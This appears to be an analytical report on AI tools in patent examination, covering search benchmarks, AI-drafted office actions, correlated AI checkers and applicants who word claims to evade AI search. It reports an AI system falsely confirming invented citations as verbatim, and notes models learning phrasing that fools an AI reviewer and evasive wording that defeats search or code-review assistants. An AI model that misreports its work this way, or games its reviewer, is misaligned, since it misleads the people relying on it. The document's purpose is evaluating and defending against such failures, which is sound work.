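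Other papers report much higher recall. *FullRecall* (2025) describes a method that starts from the official descriptions of an application's classification codes, and reports 100 percent recall in every test case. This figure can't be compared with those in the table, because recall depends on the length of the list, the size of the collection and the choice of correct answers. A tool that returned the entire collection would have 100 percent recall but would be useless for searching.

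### Why examiners' citations make a poor answer key

Wang and colleagues treat the examiners' citations as authoritative. They are worth using because a professional has relied on each cited document in a decision with legal effect, and because they are available for huge numbers of applications. The usual alternative is to have an AI model decide which documents count as correct, as in the Kaggle contest. This is worse because a tool could score well by imitating that model.

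Citations record what one examiner found in a few hours. In most of GAO's focus groups, examiners said they often don't complete a thorough search, and some thought they could find closer prior art with more time. *The Patent Lottery* (2026) points out that each application goes to a single examiner, so nobody sees what others would have decided. Another examiner might also have cited different documents. And an examiner who has found one decisive document has little reason to list others that are just as good.

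Suppose eight relevant documents exist for the lure, one of them the angling magazine, and the examiner cited two of the others. Two search tools then produce lists of ten:

| | Cited documents found (of 2) | Other relevant documents found (of 6) | Recall in the benchmark | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 2 | 0 | 100% | 25% |
| Tool B | 1 | 5 | 50% | 75% |

Tool A scores higher on the benchmark, although it only repeats the examiner's work. Tool B finds the magazine, which the benchmark counts as a mistake. A test like this can't give a tool credit for finding what examiners miss, which is the main reason for an office to buy one. The low scores on Wang and colleagues' benchmark may therefore understate what the tools can do, since some of the results marked as errors may be good prior art.

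The problem is likely to get worse because examiners now have to run an AI search on nearly every application, so their future citations will partly reflect what the AI ranked highly. If researchers use those citations as an answer key, similar tools will look more accurate than they are. The USPTO also trains search models partly on citations, and if it trains new models on these, they may miss the same kinds of earlier inventions the old ones missed. The same thing can happen when a developer trains an AI reviewer on judgments people made with an earlier version's help.

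Better answer keys exist, but they take expert labour. Information retrieval researchers have long used pooling, in which experts judge the top results from many systems. With pooling, Tool B would get credit for the magazine. Pooling still misses any document that no system returns, but two independent searches allow a rough estimate of how many documents both missed. If an examiner finds four relevant documents and a second searcher finds five, including two of the examiner's four, then the second searcher seems to find about half of what exists. That suggests there are about ten relevant documents, and the two people have found seven of them. The true number is probably higher, because people tend to find the same easy documents.

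### The study that is missing

There appears to be no published study of how AI search affects the evidence patent examiners find. Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal compared AI search with older tools in an experiment, but their participants were not working examiners.

The USPTO has had good opportunities to run such a study. It gave More Like This Document to only some examiners at first. By August 2025, according to the National Law Review, it required AI search in some technology groups, about two months before requiring it in all of them. It could have compared groups with and without the tool, ideally chosen at random.

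The USPTO had a way to measure whether AI improves searches. In an earlier pilot that GAO describes, quality reviewers did their own prior art searches for randomly selected applications and gave the examiners feedback. The USPTO could repeat this without telling reviewers which examiners had used AI. If reviewers were less likely to find a better document when the examiner had used AI, the USPTO would have direct evidence that its tool helps.

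## AI that drafts the examiner's analysis, and AI that checks it

A search tool finds documents, and the examiner works out what they mean for the claim. Language models can now attempt this analysis too, matching a claim to the prior art element by element, proposing an objection, answering questions about patent law and writing the office action. Examiners who start from a draft see its conclusion before the evidence. If they miss an error in the draft, it ends up in a legal decision, whereas an irrelevant search result only wastes a few minutes of reading.

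### From a claim to a draft office action

In the earlier fishing lure example, the original claim covers a hollow floating body, a lamp and a water switch. The search has found patent A, for a night fishing lure, and patent B, for a life jacket light. The table shows how an office might use a language model at each step. The workflow is hypothetical, but offices are testing or planning tools for several of these steps.

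| Step | What the model supplies | What the examiner decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the application | A summary, and possible meanings of words such as "lamp" | How broadly to read each word |
| Comparing claim and prior art | A table that matches each element to a passage in patent A or B | Whether each passage really shows the element |
| Choosing an objection | A proposal that A and B together make the claim obvious | Whether a lure designer had a reason to combine them |
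| Writing | A draft office action with quotations | Whether to sign it, change it or start again |
| Handling the reply | A summary of the applicant's amendment and arguments | Whether the amendment answers the objection, and what to search for next |

Errors in the comparison step can be easy to miss. Suppose the angler in patent A "turns on the lamp before the lure touches the water", and the model cites this as proof of a switch that turns on the lamp when the lure touches water. An examiner who read the quotation carefully would see the mistake in seconds, but one who skimmed the table might accept the match, because the quotation is genuine and shares most of its words with the claim. The draft would then reject the claim as not new because of a lure with an ordinary manual switch.

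Omissions are harder to catch. If the lure's specification never explains how the switch detects water and the model misses this, the draft will contain no objection on that point, and an examiner could check every sentence without finding anything wrong. To notice the gap, the examiner has to test the claim against each legal requirement separately, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save. An office could help by making the model give an answer for every requirement, including those it marks as met, and cite the passages it relied on, so that the examiner has an answer to check on each point.

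The draft also depends on the search before it. In its *Digital Transformation Report 2025*, the EPO puts the accuracy of PreSearch, its automatic search tool, at about 72 percent "in 80 viewed documents" but doesn't define accuracy. If the figure means that the right documents are among the first 80 about 72 percent of the time, a model that drafted from those lists alone would lack the right documents in more than a quarter of cases. Those drafts might read just as well as the others.

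### What examiners have in 2026

The USPTO once barred its examiners and other staff from using generative AI because of concerns about security and bias, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal blog that cites a memo obtained by WIRED. By September 2026 the office had launched more than 20 AI capabilities, according to a talk by its chief information officer, Deborah Stephens, reported in *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says* (Will, 2026). The count is a poor measure of AI use in examination, because the office also uses AI in its call centres and for internal service requests. Drafting office actions was still on Stephens' list of future capabilities.

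The EPO has gone further with drafting, mostly in pilots. Its *Annual Work Plan 2026* (2025) includes a "smart communication drafting tool" for examiners and more AI in the software they use for files, tasks and searches. At a 2026 quality meeting with 71 representatives from around the world, the office presented AI systems under development for drafting, legal queries and hearing documents, according to Digital Watch's *European Patent Office expands AI use in patent examination*.

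| Office | Tool | Status | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPTO | Scout, a large language model | In use, with over 7,000 daily and weekly users | General assistance |
| USPTO | Summary plugin | In use, on over 100,000 applications so far | Summaries for examiners |
| USPTO | Office action drafting | Planned | Draft decisions |
| USPTO | Agents for examiners | Proposed | Not specified |
| EPO | Assistant in the digital file | Pilot, with wider access planned for 2026 | Answers, summaries, translations, drafts and document analysis |
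| EPO | New drafting software with an AI assistant | Pilot | Help with search communications and similar documents |
| EPO | Minutes of oral proceedings | Pilot, about 150 hearings in 2025 | Draft minutes |
| EPO | Explanations of classification symbols | In use since September 2025 | A reason for each suggested symbol, with supporting passages |
| EPO | Legal Interactive Platform | In use, open to registered users of the EPO's online services | Answers based on more than 6,000 pages of legal texts |

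The USPTO's proposal for agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, is the least specific item in the table. According to Graham, the acting Commissioner for Patents said that agents could speed up review "because you can pick up the phone and have conversations". The Commissioner seems to expect much of the gain to come from examiners talking to applicants sooner. An agent that prepares an examiner for a phone call poses different risks from one that writes the rejection.

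Minutes of the EPO's oral proceedings, the hearings at which parties argue their case, are a good first use for AI drafting. The examiners who write the minutes were in the room, so they can compare the draft with what they heard, although memory is an imperfect check on a long hearing. The EPO estimates that the pilot saved 15 days of examiners' work, or about 48 minutes per hearing if a day has eight hours. It doesn't say how many mistakes examiners had to correct.

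The classification explanations are closer to the reasoning in an office action. The EPO says they increase confidence in AI classification and make it easier to audit, but these are different benefits. An examiner can audit a suggestion by reading the passage the model cites, but a fluent explanation may also increase the examiner's confidence in a wrong symbol.

In March 2026, the EPO announced another tool, built with the French AI company Mistral, which it expected to make assessing applications more efficient (Lennox, 2026, *EPO Looks To Grant Patents More Efficiently With New AI Tool*). The tool is probably the text recognition system the EPO had said it was developing with Mistral for 2026, which turns images of patent pages into text and is meant to handle complex layouts. If so, it doesn't judge whether an invention deserves a patent, but its errors could affect that judgement. If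 it misreads a temperature in an old chemical patent, for example, every later tool that uses the text will start from the wrong number.

European law doesn't allow an applicant to add anything to an application that the original filing did not contain. The lure's maker could therefore add the blinking lamp to the claim only if the original application disclosed it. In 2026 the EPO also wants its examiners to document their checks for such added matter more fully, but its work plan doesn't say that AI will do the checking. A language model could help, since all the evidence is in one file. It would compare the amended claim with the original text and point to the passage that supports each change, for the examiner to read. If it found no support, the examiner would only have to search the original application to confirm this.

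### Who is responsible for the decision

The EPO has the clearer rule, which is that examiners, and the formalities officers who handle procedural paperwork, remain responsible for verifying the AI assistant's output and for their own decisions. Digital Watch likewise reports that humans remain responsible for final examination decisions. At the USPTO, Stephens described the office's philosophy as "the examiner leads, and AI is a supportive assistant". An examiner with signing authority still has to approve each office action.

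However, some decisions at the EPO are automated. The office's software grants or rejects certain procedural requests and closes some proceedings in which the applicant has lost their rights, while staff mainly handle exceptions. Much of this work, such as checking whether a fee arrived on time, needs no technical judgement. But the EPO also planned to begin moving in 2026 towards automatic AI-based "technical acceptance" of files, a part of routing that depends on the subject matter. It expected this to free up the equivalent of about 18 full-time staff.

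Making examiners responsible for AI output does not give them time to check it. None of these statements sets a minimum time for verification or lists what an examiner must verify, and people often accept fluent drafts that contain mistakes. The USPTO is more specific about documents that outsiders submit. Under its guidance on using AI in legal proceedings, it may expect filers to find out how a document was prepared, consider whether that process introduced errors or omissions, and verify every factual and legal statement. A patent office could apply the same standard to its own AI drafts.

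### How well models judge patentability

Neither Will's account of Stephens' talk nor the EPO's report on its pilots includes an accuracy figure for AI-assisted drafts. Stephens said the USPTO would make sure AI was sound before releasing it, and that the office was "looking at adoption metrics and usage all the time". The Inspector General had already criticised the office for judging AI search by usage figures.

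In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, two AI agents that drafted office actions agreed with the examiner's decision about 87 percent of the time. This figure means little without a baseline, because US examiners reject most applications in the first office action, and a program could agree with them often by rejecting everything.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 applications, of which examiners rejected 870 and allowed 130:

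| Program | Agrees on rejected applications | Agrees on allowed applications | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 870 of 870 | 0 of 130 | 87% |
| Judges each application | 770 of 870 | 100 of 130 | 87% |

The first program does not distinguish between claims. The second would allow most of the claims that examiners allowed, but also 100 that they rejected. An office that saw only the total could not tell the two programs apart. This may help explain why the two agents in the benchmark had almost the same agreement rate even though one relied on far more of the examiners' evidence than the other. If both agents rejected most claims, the quality of their evidence would barely affect the total. The agreement rates alone don't show whether they did.

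Examiners also make mistakes, so a model that disagreed with an examiner's decision might be right. The agent with the best search results used Claude Opus 5, and developers have since released stronger models. These may agree with examiners more often, but an office would still need to know which kinds of cases the models get wrong and whether their reasons are sound.

A better test would give the model the same prior art with two versions of a claim. In the lure example, the model would receive patents A and B with either the original claim or the claim with the blinking lamp. Experts would agree in advance that the first claim is obvious from these patents and the second is not. A program that rejected everything would always get one of the two wrong. The test would also show whether the model detects the one feature that matters in a page of familiar text.

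Offices could learn from their pilots by comparing each AI draft with the version the examiner signs. If examiners often replace the explanation of why someone would combine two documents, the model probably handles that part badly. The comparison would miss errors that examiners left in, so somebody would still have to check a sample of signed decisions from scratch.

### A lawyer with two AI systems

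*In re Mitchell*, a disciplinary case at the USPTO, shows how a second AI check can fail. Brian Mitchell, a patent attorney, represented the firearms accessories maker Magpul in a patent lawsuit over ammunition magazines. In claim construction, the two sides argue over how the court should interpret disputed words in the patent claims. They support their interpretations with the intrinsic record, which consists of the patent and its prosecution history (the file of exchanges between the applicant and the patent office).

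In April 2025 Mitchell submitted a chart covering ten disputed terms. According to Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI*, only two of the chart's 22 citations to the patents' written descriptions were real, and none of its 26 citations to the prosecution history were. The citations looked exact. One entry in Magpul and Mission First Tactical's *Joint Claim Construction Chart* (2025) gives column 4, lines 32 to 36, and then a quotation about the curve of the magazine, with square brackets around a capital letter as if someone had carefully adapted the original.

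Mitchell told the judge that he had used two "top of the line" AI systems. He said he had uploaded the record to the first and asked it to find supporting citations. At his request, it confirmed that the quotations were verbatim and then double-checked its work. He then gave the results to the second system, which he said "compounded the problem".

Accounts differ on how much of the chart came from AI. Kline (2026), in *In re Mitchell*, writes that one system drafted the proposed interpretations and the other reviewed them. In Magpul and Mission First Tactical's *Joint Status Report* (2025), filed that April, Magpul's side stated that the interpretations were grounded in the record, that AI had helped assemble the citations, and that it had used the second system "to cross-check the citations". That account is first-hand, but Mitchell had an interest in defending the interpretations. The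 filing doesn't specify whether the second system had the patents and the prosecution history or only the chart, but it acknowledges that Mitchell had not checked the citations against the source documents as thoroughly as he should have.

About two weeks after the chart was filed, the other side's lawyers found errors in two of the ten terms and reported them. Mitchell reviewed his whole part of the chart and sent them a corrected version the next day. The check that would have kept the errors out of the filing therefore took about a day. Mitchell also told the court that he had taken on more work than he could manage alone, a problem many patent examiners would recognise.

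Law360 reported that Mitchell lost his leading role in the case, and that the opposing lawyer put the cost of dealing with the errors at around $10,000. More than a year later, on 27 August 2026, the USPTO posted an order publicly reprimanding him, according to *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites* (Nikolaidis, 2026). The article describes it as the office's first disciplinary order over AI-invented citations to the intrinsic record. Judge Choe-Groves dealt with a similar case in a 2026 opinion, in which a patent lawyer in Delaware had disclosed AI errors in another joint claim construction brief.

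The court had the advantage of an opposing party who read the chart closely and wanted it to be wrong. Patent offices often lack such a reader, and nobody reads an AI draft that way when it wrongly allows a claim.

### What a second check is worth

Suppose each of two checkers misses a fraction *p* of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error with probability *p*². If they tend to miss the same errors, the probability is higher:

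P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 for independent checkers and 1 for checkers that always miss the same errors. If each checker scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, each score has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the two scores have covariance P(both miss) − *p*². The correlation *ρ* is the covariance divided by the variance, and solving for P(both miss) gives the formula.

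The table shows what happens when each checker misses 20 percent of errors:

| Correlation *ρ* | Errors both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, three times as many errors get past both checkers as when they are independent. A less accurate second checker can therefore be the better choice. Suppose the second checker is a hurried person who misses 40 percent of errors, but independently of the AI. Together, the person and the AI miss 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percent, compared with 12 percent for the two more accurate but correlated checkers.

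Mitchell's citations went through three AI checks, two by the system that produced them and one by the other system. If each check had independently missed one false citation in five, fewer than 1 in 100 would have survived all three. On average, about 0.4 of 46 false citations would have survived, yet 46 reached the court. This calculation is only illustrative, because the second system may have added some of the false citations itself, and nobody knows how often these systems miss such errors. But the checks would have to be very poor, strongly correlated, or both to produce that result.

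A model that checks a draft can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it, for several reasons. The two may have learned from much of the same text and share its misunderstandings. If the checking model reads the draft's argument before forming its own view, it may go along with it. Both may also work from the same incomplete list of documents and miss a decisive one outside it. Using a different model to check mainly helps with the first problem. For the others, an office could give the checking model the claim and its own search access but withhold the draft, and ask an examiner to look at any disagreement. The examiner could also form an independent view by noting a likely objection before opening the draft.

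Access to sources matters just as much. A checker that sees only a citation can judge only whether it looks plausible, and fabricated citations often do. Two independent checkers that each miss 95 percent of fabricated citations will together still miss about 90 percent. If Mitchell's second system had only the chart, a better model would not have helped much. An ordinary text search of the patents and the prosecution history would have flagged the invented quotations, though badly scanned pages could have caused some errors.

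A patent office could build that search into its drafting software, which would confirm that every cited document exists, predates the application and contains the quoted words before an examiner sees the draft. Examiners could then focus on questions the software can't settle, such as the one about the angler who turns on the lamp *before* the lure touches the water. The same approach works for AI-written code or research. Software can run the tests and look up the references, and the human reviewer can focus on whether the tests and references support the conclusion.

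An office could also measure the correlation by planting 100 known errors in test drafts and having both checkers review them. If each missed 20, including 12 that both missed, the correlation would be (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.5. The planted errors should resemble the ones models make, including omitted objections, because two checkers that catch every invented quotation may still overlook the same gap in an argument.

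## Applicants who write for the machine, and applications written by AI

The invented citations in *In re Mitchell* were apparently an accident. Applicants can also mislead an AI assistant on purpose, because it searches with text they wrote. Patent law lets them define their own terms, so the inventor of the lit fishing lure could claim "a buoyant angling attractor with an immersion-responsive luminous element". A search for "lure" and "lamp" would miss that wording. A vector model would probably connect "luminous element" with "lamp", but it might rank industrial lighting above the 2003 angling magazine that shows the whole invention.

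The inventor gets a patent if the examiner misses the magazine. A competitor may find the magazine later and challenge the patent, and a US court can refuse to enforce a patent whose owner deliberately hid important prior art, but challenges are rare.

Odd wording often has innocent causes. New technologies lack settled names, and a broad term covers more products ("luminous element" would include a chemical glow stick). The examiner usually can't tell why an applicant chose the wording, but it makes the search worse whatever the reason.

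### What the AI never receives

Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020), in *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities*, called this problem input incompleteness, a bias in a model's predictions that arises when its input lacks important information, which somebody may have left out strategically. A developer can address the more familiar bias from training data by correcting the data and retraining the model, but the next applicant can still leave out the word that links the invention to the prior art. A person who knows the field may be able to supply that word.

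Choudhury and colleagues used observational data and an experiment to study the problem in patent examination. Both supported their view that domain expertise can make up for information missing from the input. The observational data alone would be weak evidence, because examiners who adopt a new tool may differ from other examiners in skill or in the cases they handle.

In the experiment, business students took the examiner's role and searched for prior art against a single application. Chance decided whether a student used an AI search tool or older Boolean search, and whether the student received guidance from someone with expertise in the field. This design can show whether AI and expertise are complements, meaning that each is worth more in the presence of the other. Here are invented figures for the share of students who find the decisive document:

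| | Without expert guidance | With expert guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean search | 20% | 30% |
| AI search | 25% | 50% |

In this example, AI search adds 5 percentage points without guidance and 20 with it, so AI search and guidance are complements. A trial that gave everyone guidance would make the tool look four times as useful as it is to a novice who has none.

In the real experiment, Choudhury and colleagues found that AI search was biased towards documents whose text resembled the claims, and that people needed domain expertise to find the most relevant ones. They also found that "vintage-specific" skills, which suit one generation of technology, mattered. Someone with computing skill can get more out of a newer tool, but they won't know from that skill alone that makers of life jackets solved the lure's switching problem years ago. A patent office that trains its examiners to use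 AI search therefore still needs examiners who know the field.

The study used students with no experience of patents, who may accept the top of a ranked list more readily than examiners would, so the harm in a real office could be smaller than in the experiment. It tested only one application, and the size of the effect surely depends on how that application was worded. It also used Sigma, an early tool that the USPTO has since replaced.

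The study's findings about the quality of the tools are out of date, as the benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows. But *FullRecall* cites research that describes inconsistent terminology and varied language as persistent barriers to patent search. Wang and colleagues used real applications, so their recall figures average over plain and evasive wording, and a tool could raise that average mostly by getting better at plainly worded applications. The study's finding about expertise seems more likely to last than a finding about any particular tool, since even a better model can't read what the applicant left out.

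### Rewriting a claim until the objection disappears

Applicants can now use AI to revise their claims against a simulated examiner. *ToC* (2025) describes a system of several language model agents that search for better versions of a claim. One agent receives each claim element found in the prior art, along with the evidence and reasoning for that finding. It must modify the claim so that the prior art no longer discloses it, while keeping the invention workable and the protection suitably broad. For each edit, it must also explain why the evidence no longer matches the new text.

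Patent attorneys do this legitimately every day, because narrowing a claim around the prior art is what the process is supposed to achieve. But the agent can choose among ten kinds of edit, and some of them shouldn't affect the verdict. Suppose an old document shows every element of the original lure claim:

| Edit | Effect on the lure claim | Should it make the claim new? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a limitation | The lamp must switch itself off after ten minutes | Yes, if the old document shows no such timer |
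| Replace a synonym | "Lamp" becomes "light-emitting element" | No |
| Change the order | The switch comes before the lamp | No |
| Drop an element | The claim no longer mentions the switch | No, a shorter claim covers more |

A careful examiner would accept only the first edit. A text comparison may react to all four, and a system that tries many versions will keep whichever ones pass. If synonyms can get an application past the simulated examiner, the system can find this flaw even if nobody meant to deceive the office. The same can happen when a developer trains a model to satisfy an AI reviewer, because the model may learn which phrasing gets past the reviewer instead of learning to do better work.

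Companies already sell AI that writes amendments. *Grounded Revision vs. Prior Injection* (2026) names PatentGPT and IPRally Drafter, which retrieve earlier examples to guide the text, and reports no known peer-reviewed evaluation of such products. The paper therefore tested four language models on 100 cases to see whether they addressed the feature the examiner had challenged or used stock patent phrases instead. The cases came from 7,385 real sets of documents, each containing a claim, the examiner's rejection, the cited prior art and the amended claim.

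Showing the four models earlier examples did not consistently make any of them copy the examples' phrasing, as the pessimistic prediction had held it would. Examples chosen at random or for their structure changed the use of stock phrases only slightly, and often in opposite directions. This is mildly reassuring about one kind of empty amendment, but an amendment can address the right feature and still change only the feature's name.

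### Broad claims first, long lists of references

Applicants can also take advantage of the examiner's schedule. In a 2023 USPTO survey that GAO cites, examiners described applicants who first file claims so broad that they obscure the invention, then amend them heavily after the first office action. The lure's maker might begin by claiming "a floating device with a light source", which an examiner could quickly reject by citing an older illuminated buoy. The maker would then add the water switch, the blinking lamp and three other features, and the examiner would have to search for all of them in the shorter time the office allows for later office actions. One examiner told GAO that this time was four hours, and that nobody could re-examine a completely rewritten set of claims that quickly.

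Survey respondents believed that applicants do this to force the office to allow the patent. USPTO officials confirmed the practice but said that applicants may not know when they file whether the invention will sell, so they spend little on the first claims and pay for better ones once the product looks promising. Each explanation could be true of some applicants. GAO reported what examiners said and did not measure how often applicants use the tactic or how often it works.

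An AI tool gives less protection here than its accuracy on finished claims suggests. If the examiner searches with the first claim alone, the tool looks for floating lights. Searching early for features in the specification, as the USPTO asks examiners to do, helps if the applicant described the later features prominently, but much less if they appear in one sentence among hundreds of possible variations.

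The second tactic uses the information disclosure statement, the applicant's list of known prior art. Some examiners told GAO that applicants submit huge lists knowing that nobody will have time to read them properly. If the angling magazine is number 143 of 200, the examiner may never open it, even though the applicant has disclosed it. USPTO officials suggested that applicants may instead submit long lists because they fear being accused of hiding something.

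That fear has a basis in law. ACC Docket's *Duty of Disclosure for Patent Applicants* contrasts the American duty to disclose known prior art with the practice in most of the world. It describes "cross-citing", in which a legal department automatically copies the citations from every related patent. Companies that file many patents typically do this to reduce their risk, so the lists can grow very long even when nobody plans to bury a document.

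The USPTO has tested how much these lists matter. The 36 examiners in its research unit first answered 236 surveys about them between March and May 2024. In applications with more than 100 references, about 29 percent of the lists took less than an hour to review and about 41 percent took three to four hours. An examiner who spends four hours on more than 100 references has, on average, less than two and a half minutes for each.

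In the second test, one group of examiners searched for prior art before looking at the list. The other group decided whether the application was patentable before reading the list. In GAO's preliminary results, about 93 percent of this second group kept their decision after reading it. The lists may have added little to what the examiners had already found. But people may also be reluctant to revise a decision they have just made, and a hurried reader can miss the one reference that matters. To separate these explanations, the office could plant a document known to be decisive in some of the lists and count how many examiners notice it.

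More applicants are asking for another round of examination after a final rejection. Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* attributes this partly to the office reducing its backlog of new applications. As examiners finish more first reviews, more applicants reach the later stages, so the rise isn't evidence that applicants have become more strategic.

### How good AI-written applications are

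In September 2023, attorneys at a public event thought AI was far from able to handle many drafting tasks (Davis 2023, *AI Not Yet Ready To Take Patent Drafting Jobs, Attys Say*). By 2026, current and former in-house counsel from Google and Meta were saying that AI drafting was improving rapidly (Law360, *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*). They added that experienced attorneys in blind tests often judge AI-drafted patents better than those written by people.

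These are conference remarks by people at companies that develop AI, and "often" is vague. Still, blinding matters because it stops attorneys from marking a draft down merely because a machine wrote it. An earlier experiment by an attorney, described in Managing IP's *Testing the limits*, had the opposite result. The AI assistants correctly identified between a third and two thirds of an invention's technical effects, depending on the assistant. *Testing the limits* concludes that they could answer targeted questions but not yet draft. The article is sponsored and undated, and is probably weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

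AI adoption looks wide but uneven. Juristat's *IP Counsel Cafe 2026*, a software vendor's report on a meeting of in-house counsel, found that almost every patent department used AI somewhere, usually because individuals had started using it. It also found that AI had improved quality more than it had saved time, and that large savings might still be a year or more away.

A blind comparison by attorneys measures whether the application serves the client. A draft can win because it is clearer and more complete, which also helps the examiner, or because it claims more, leaves more room for later amendment, or describes the invention in terms that don't invite an obvious comparison. A patent office would want to know whether examiners decide correctly as often on AI-written applications as on human-written ones, but there appears to be no published test of this.

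### The flood that had not arrived by 2025

Patent applications fell in the United States and Australia in 2025, although offices might expect many more of them if AI makes them easy to write. US applications fell by 9 percent to their lowest level since 2019, after seven years of growth, according to *US Patent Applications Plunge After Years Of Growth* (Davis, 2026). Australia received 22,420 standard applications in the first ten months of 2025, down more than 9 percent from 24,777 in the same period of 2024, according to the Australian patent blog Patentology (2025).

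Neither figure measures how many applicants used AI, and their share could have grown while total filings fell. Costs and business conditions also affect filings, so without AI the fall might have been larger. In April 2026 the USPTO announced that it was issuing more first office actions than it received new applications within a fiscal year, for the first time in nearly a decade. Its stock of unexamined applications had dropped to about 777,000. A surge in applications may still come, but none had overwhelmed the office by that point.

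AI can also add work by making each application longer, even if fewer are filed. If applications became 20 percent longer and their number fell by 9 percent, examiners would have about 9 percent more text to read (0.91 × 1.2 = 1.09). The 20 percent is invented, but an office could easily measure the real change by counting the words, claims and references in each year's applications.

### What applicants must tell the office

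Barnes & Thornburg's *All AI Patent Assistance Is Not Created Equal* distinguishes between using AI to help conceive an invention and using it to help write up an invention that a person conceived. Only people can be inventors under US law, so a company that asked a model for new lure designs and applied to patent one unchanged could have no valid inventor to name. *AI IP Year in Review* notes that the USPTO issued new guidance on AI-assisted inventions in 2025.

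An inventor who designed the lure and asked a model only to describe it doesn't have this problem. The USPTO's 2024 guidance on AI tools created no general duty to report their use in drafting, but whoever signs the application is still responsible for its accuracy. The EPO also holds applicants responsible for what they file, whether or not AI helped prepare it.

This approach is sensible, because a false statement in an application does the same harm whoever wrote it, and a duty to report AI use would soon cover nearly every application. But it leaves offices without a simple way to find out whether their examiners and search tools do worse on AI-written text. They could learn this from a voluntary, confidential survey of a random sample of applicants.

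### Machine-written text as prior art

Machine-written text can also affect later applications, because offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, and the text then joins the collection that examiners search. Anyone can also publish machine-generated descriptions of products that nobody has built.

Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* summarises a paper that predicts patent offices will wrongly grant more patents and wrongly reject more applications. Offices would grant more patents that describe their inventions poorly, because AI can produce a convincing description of something that doesn't work. Examiners already tend to prioritise novelty and obviousness over the quality of the disclosure. Offices would also reject more good applications because of earlier AI-generated text.

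The second prediction depends on what counts as a disclosure. To show that a claim isn't new, an earlier document must enable a skilled person to make the claimed thing. A machine-written sentence about a floating lure with a lamp and a water switch might be enough, since a lure designer could build one from it. A chemist, though, would learn very little from a machine-written list of a million compounds about how to make any of them. But US examiners may presume that a publication meets this standard until the applicant shows otherwise, so the applicant would have to pay to argue that it doesn't.

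Machine-written text could also make a ranked search harder. Suppose the angling magazine ranks 15th for the lure, and someone publishes 200 machine-written variations on lit lures that all rank above it. The magazine falls to 215th, and an examiner who reads the first 100 results never sees it. This does no harm if one of the variations discloses the claim and came out early enough to be used instead, but it does if the variations are worded like the claim and lack the element that matters.

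All this is still a forecast. No one seems to have published a count of how much machine-written text the offices' collections contain, or how often examiners cite it. The USPTO's compulsory Similarity Search covers only patent documents, so AI-drafted applications can crowd its results but text on the open web can't. The first large groups of those applications are already in the collection.

### Testing an assistant on work written to defeat it

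When applicants can choose how to write, average accuracy is a poor guide to how much protection an assistant provides. To use invented figures, suppose a search tool finds the decisive document for 90 percent of plainly written applications and 30 percent of evasive ones.

| Share of applications with evasive wording | Decisive documents found overall |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One in ten | 84% |
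| Half | 60% |
| All | 30% |

Among 1,000 applications, the tool would miss 90 documents for the 900 plain ones and 70 for the 100 evasive ones, so a tenth of the applications would account for 44 percent of the misses. An office that measured only the overall accuracy of 84 percent might be satisfied with it. If applicants noticed that evasive wording worked, more of them would use it, and the tool's accuracy would fall even though nobody had changed it.

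To measure the gap, a patent office could take old cases in which examiners know the decisive document, and ask a patent attorney to rewrite each claim to hide its connection to that document without changing what the claim covers. It could then run both versions through the search tool and compare the results. *PATENTWRITER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written patent abstracts, uses a simple form of this idea by adding typing errors, swapped words and substitute terms to claims, such as "cationic wetting agent" for "cationic surfactant". A real opponent would try harder, so the office could also use a claim-rewriting system like the one in *ToC* to attack the search tool directly.

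Examiners should take part in the test, because Choudhury and colleagues' results suggest that an expert can catch some of what the tool misses. The office would need to run the test with both specialists and examiners from neighbouring fields, and repeat it whenever applicants have had time to adapt.

The same test works for an AI assistant that reviews code. An engineer could take a program with a known security flaw and rename one variable to "validated_input", although nothing in the program validates it. If the assistant reports the flaw in the original but approves the renamed version, it is relying on the author's description of the code.

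## What happens to the time that AI saves

Suppose an AI search tool saves an examiner two hours on the fishing lure application. The examiner could spend them looking for the 2003 angling magazine, or thinking harder about whether a lure designer would have borrowed a life jacket's switch. But the patent office could raise the examiner's output goal, and then the two hours would go to the next application.

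### Counts, bonuses and unpaid hours

The USPTO measures examiners' output in units called counts. A first office action earns 1.25 counts, and each later step, such as a second office action after the applicant replies, earns at most 0.5. Examiners who spend fewer hours on examination have a lower output goal. GAO points out that the count system encourages examiners to spend their time on the first office action and hurry through the later ones, no matter how much new material the applicant has sent since.

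Examiners can earn bonuses for output and timeliness but not for quality. In fiscal year 2021 the USPTO gave output and quality equal weight in performance appraisals, but it has not assessed whether examinations became more thorough. One examiner told GAO that people can keep their jobs after getting "dinged for quality" but lose them if they miss their output goals.

Extra time is hard to get. One examiner called asking for it "a cardinal sin", and another said supervisors typically grant one or two hours. Examiners in all six of GAO's focus groups said they or their colleagues work unpaid hours to keep up. Some described examiners who examine applications while on paid leave. The leave lowers their output goal, but the work still counts towards that goal. GAO did not measure how common this is.

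Unpaid work makes it hard to tell how much time a tool has saved. If an examiner spends 22 hours on an application for which the office allows 20, a tool that saves two hours eliminates the unpaid work, but the office would see no change in its recorded output or quality. If the office then raised the output goal to reflect the two hours saved, the examiner would have 18 hours for work that still takes 20, and would again be two hours short.

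### What examiners do with less time

The best evidence on how review time affects examiners' decisions predates the USPTO's AI search tools. US examiners get about 10 to 15 percent less time per application each time they move up a grade on the federal pay scale. The law professors Frakes and Wasserman used these promotions to study what happens when the same person has less time for the same kind of work, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant* (2017). They matched 1.4 million applications, filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012, to the pay grades of about 9,000 examiners.

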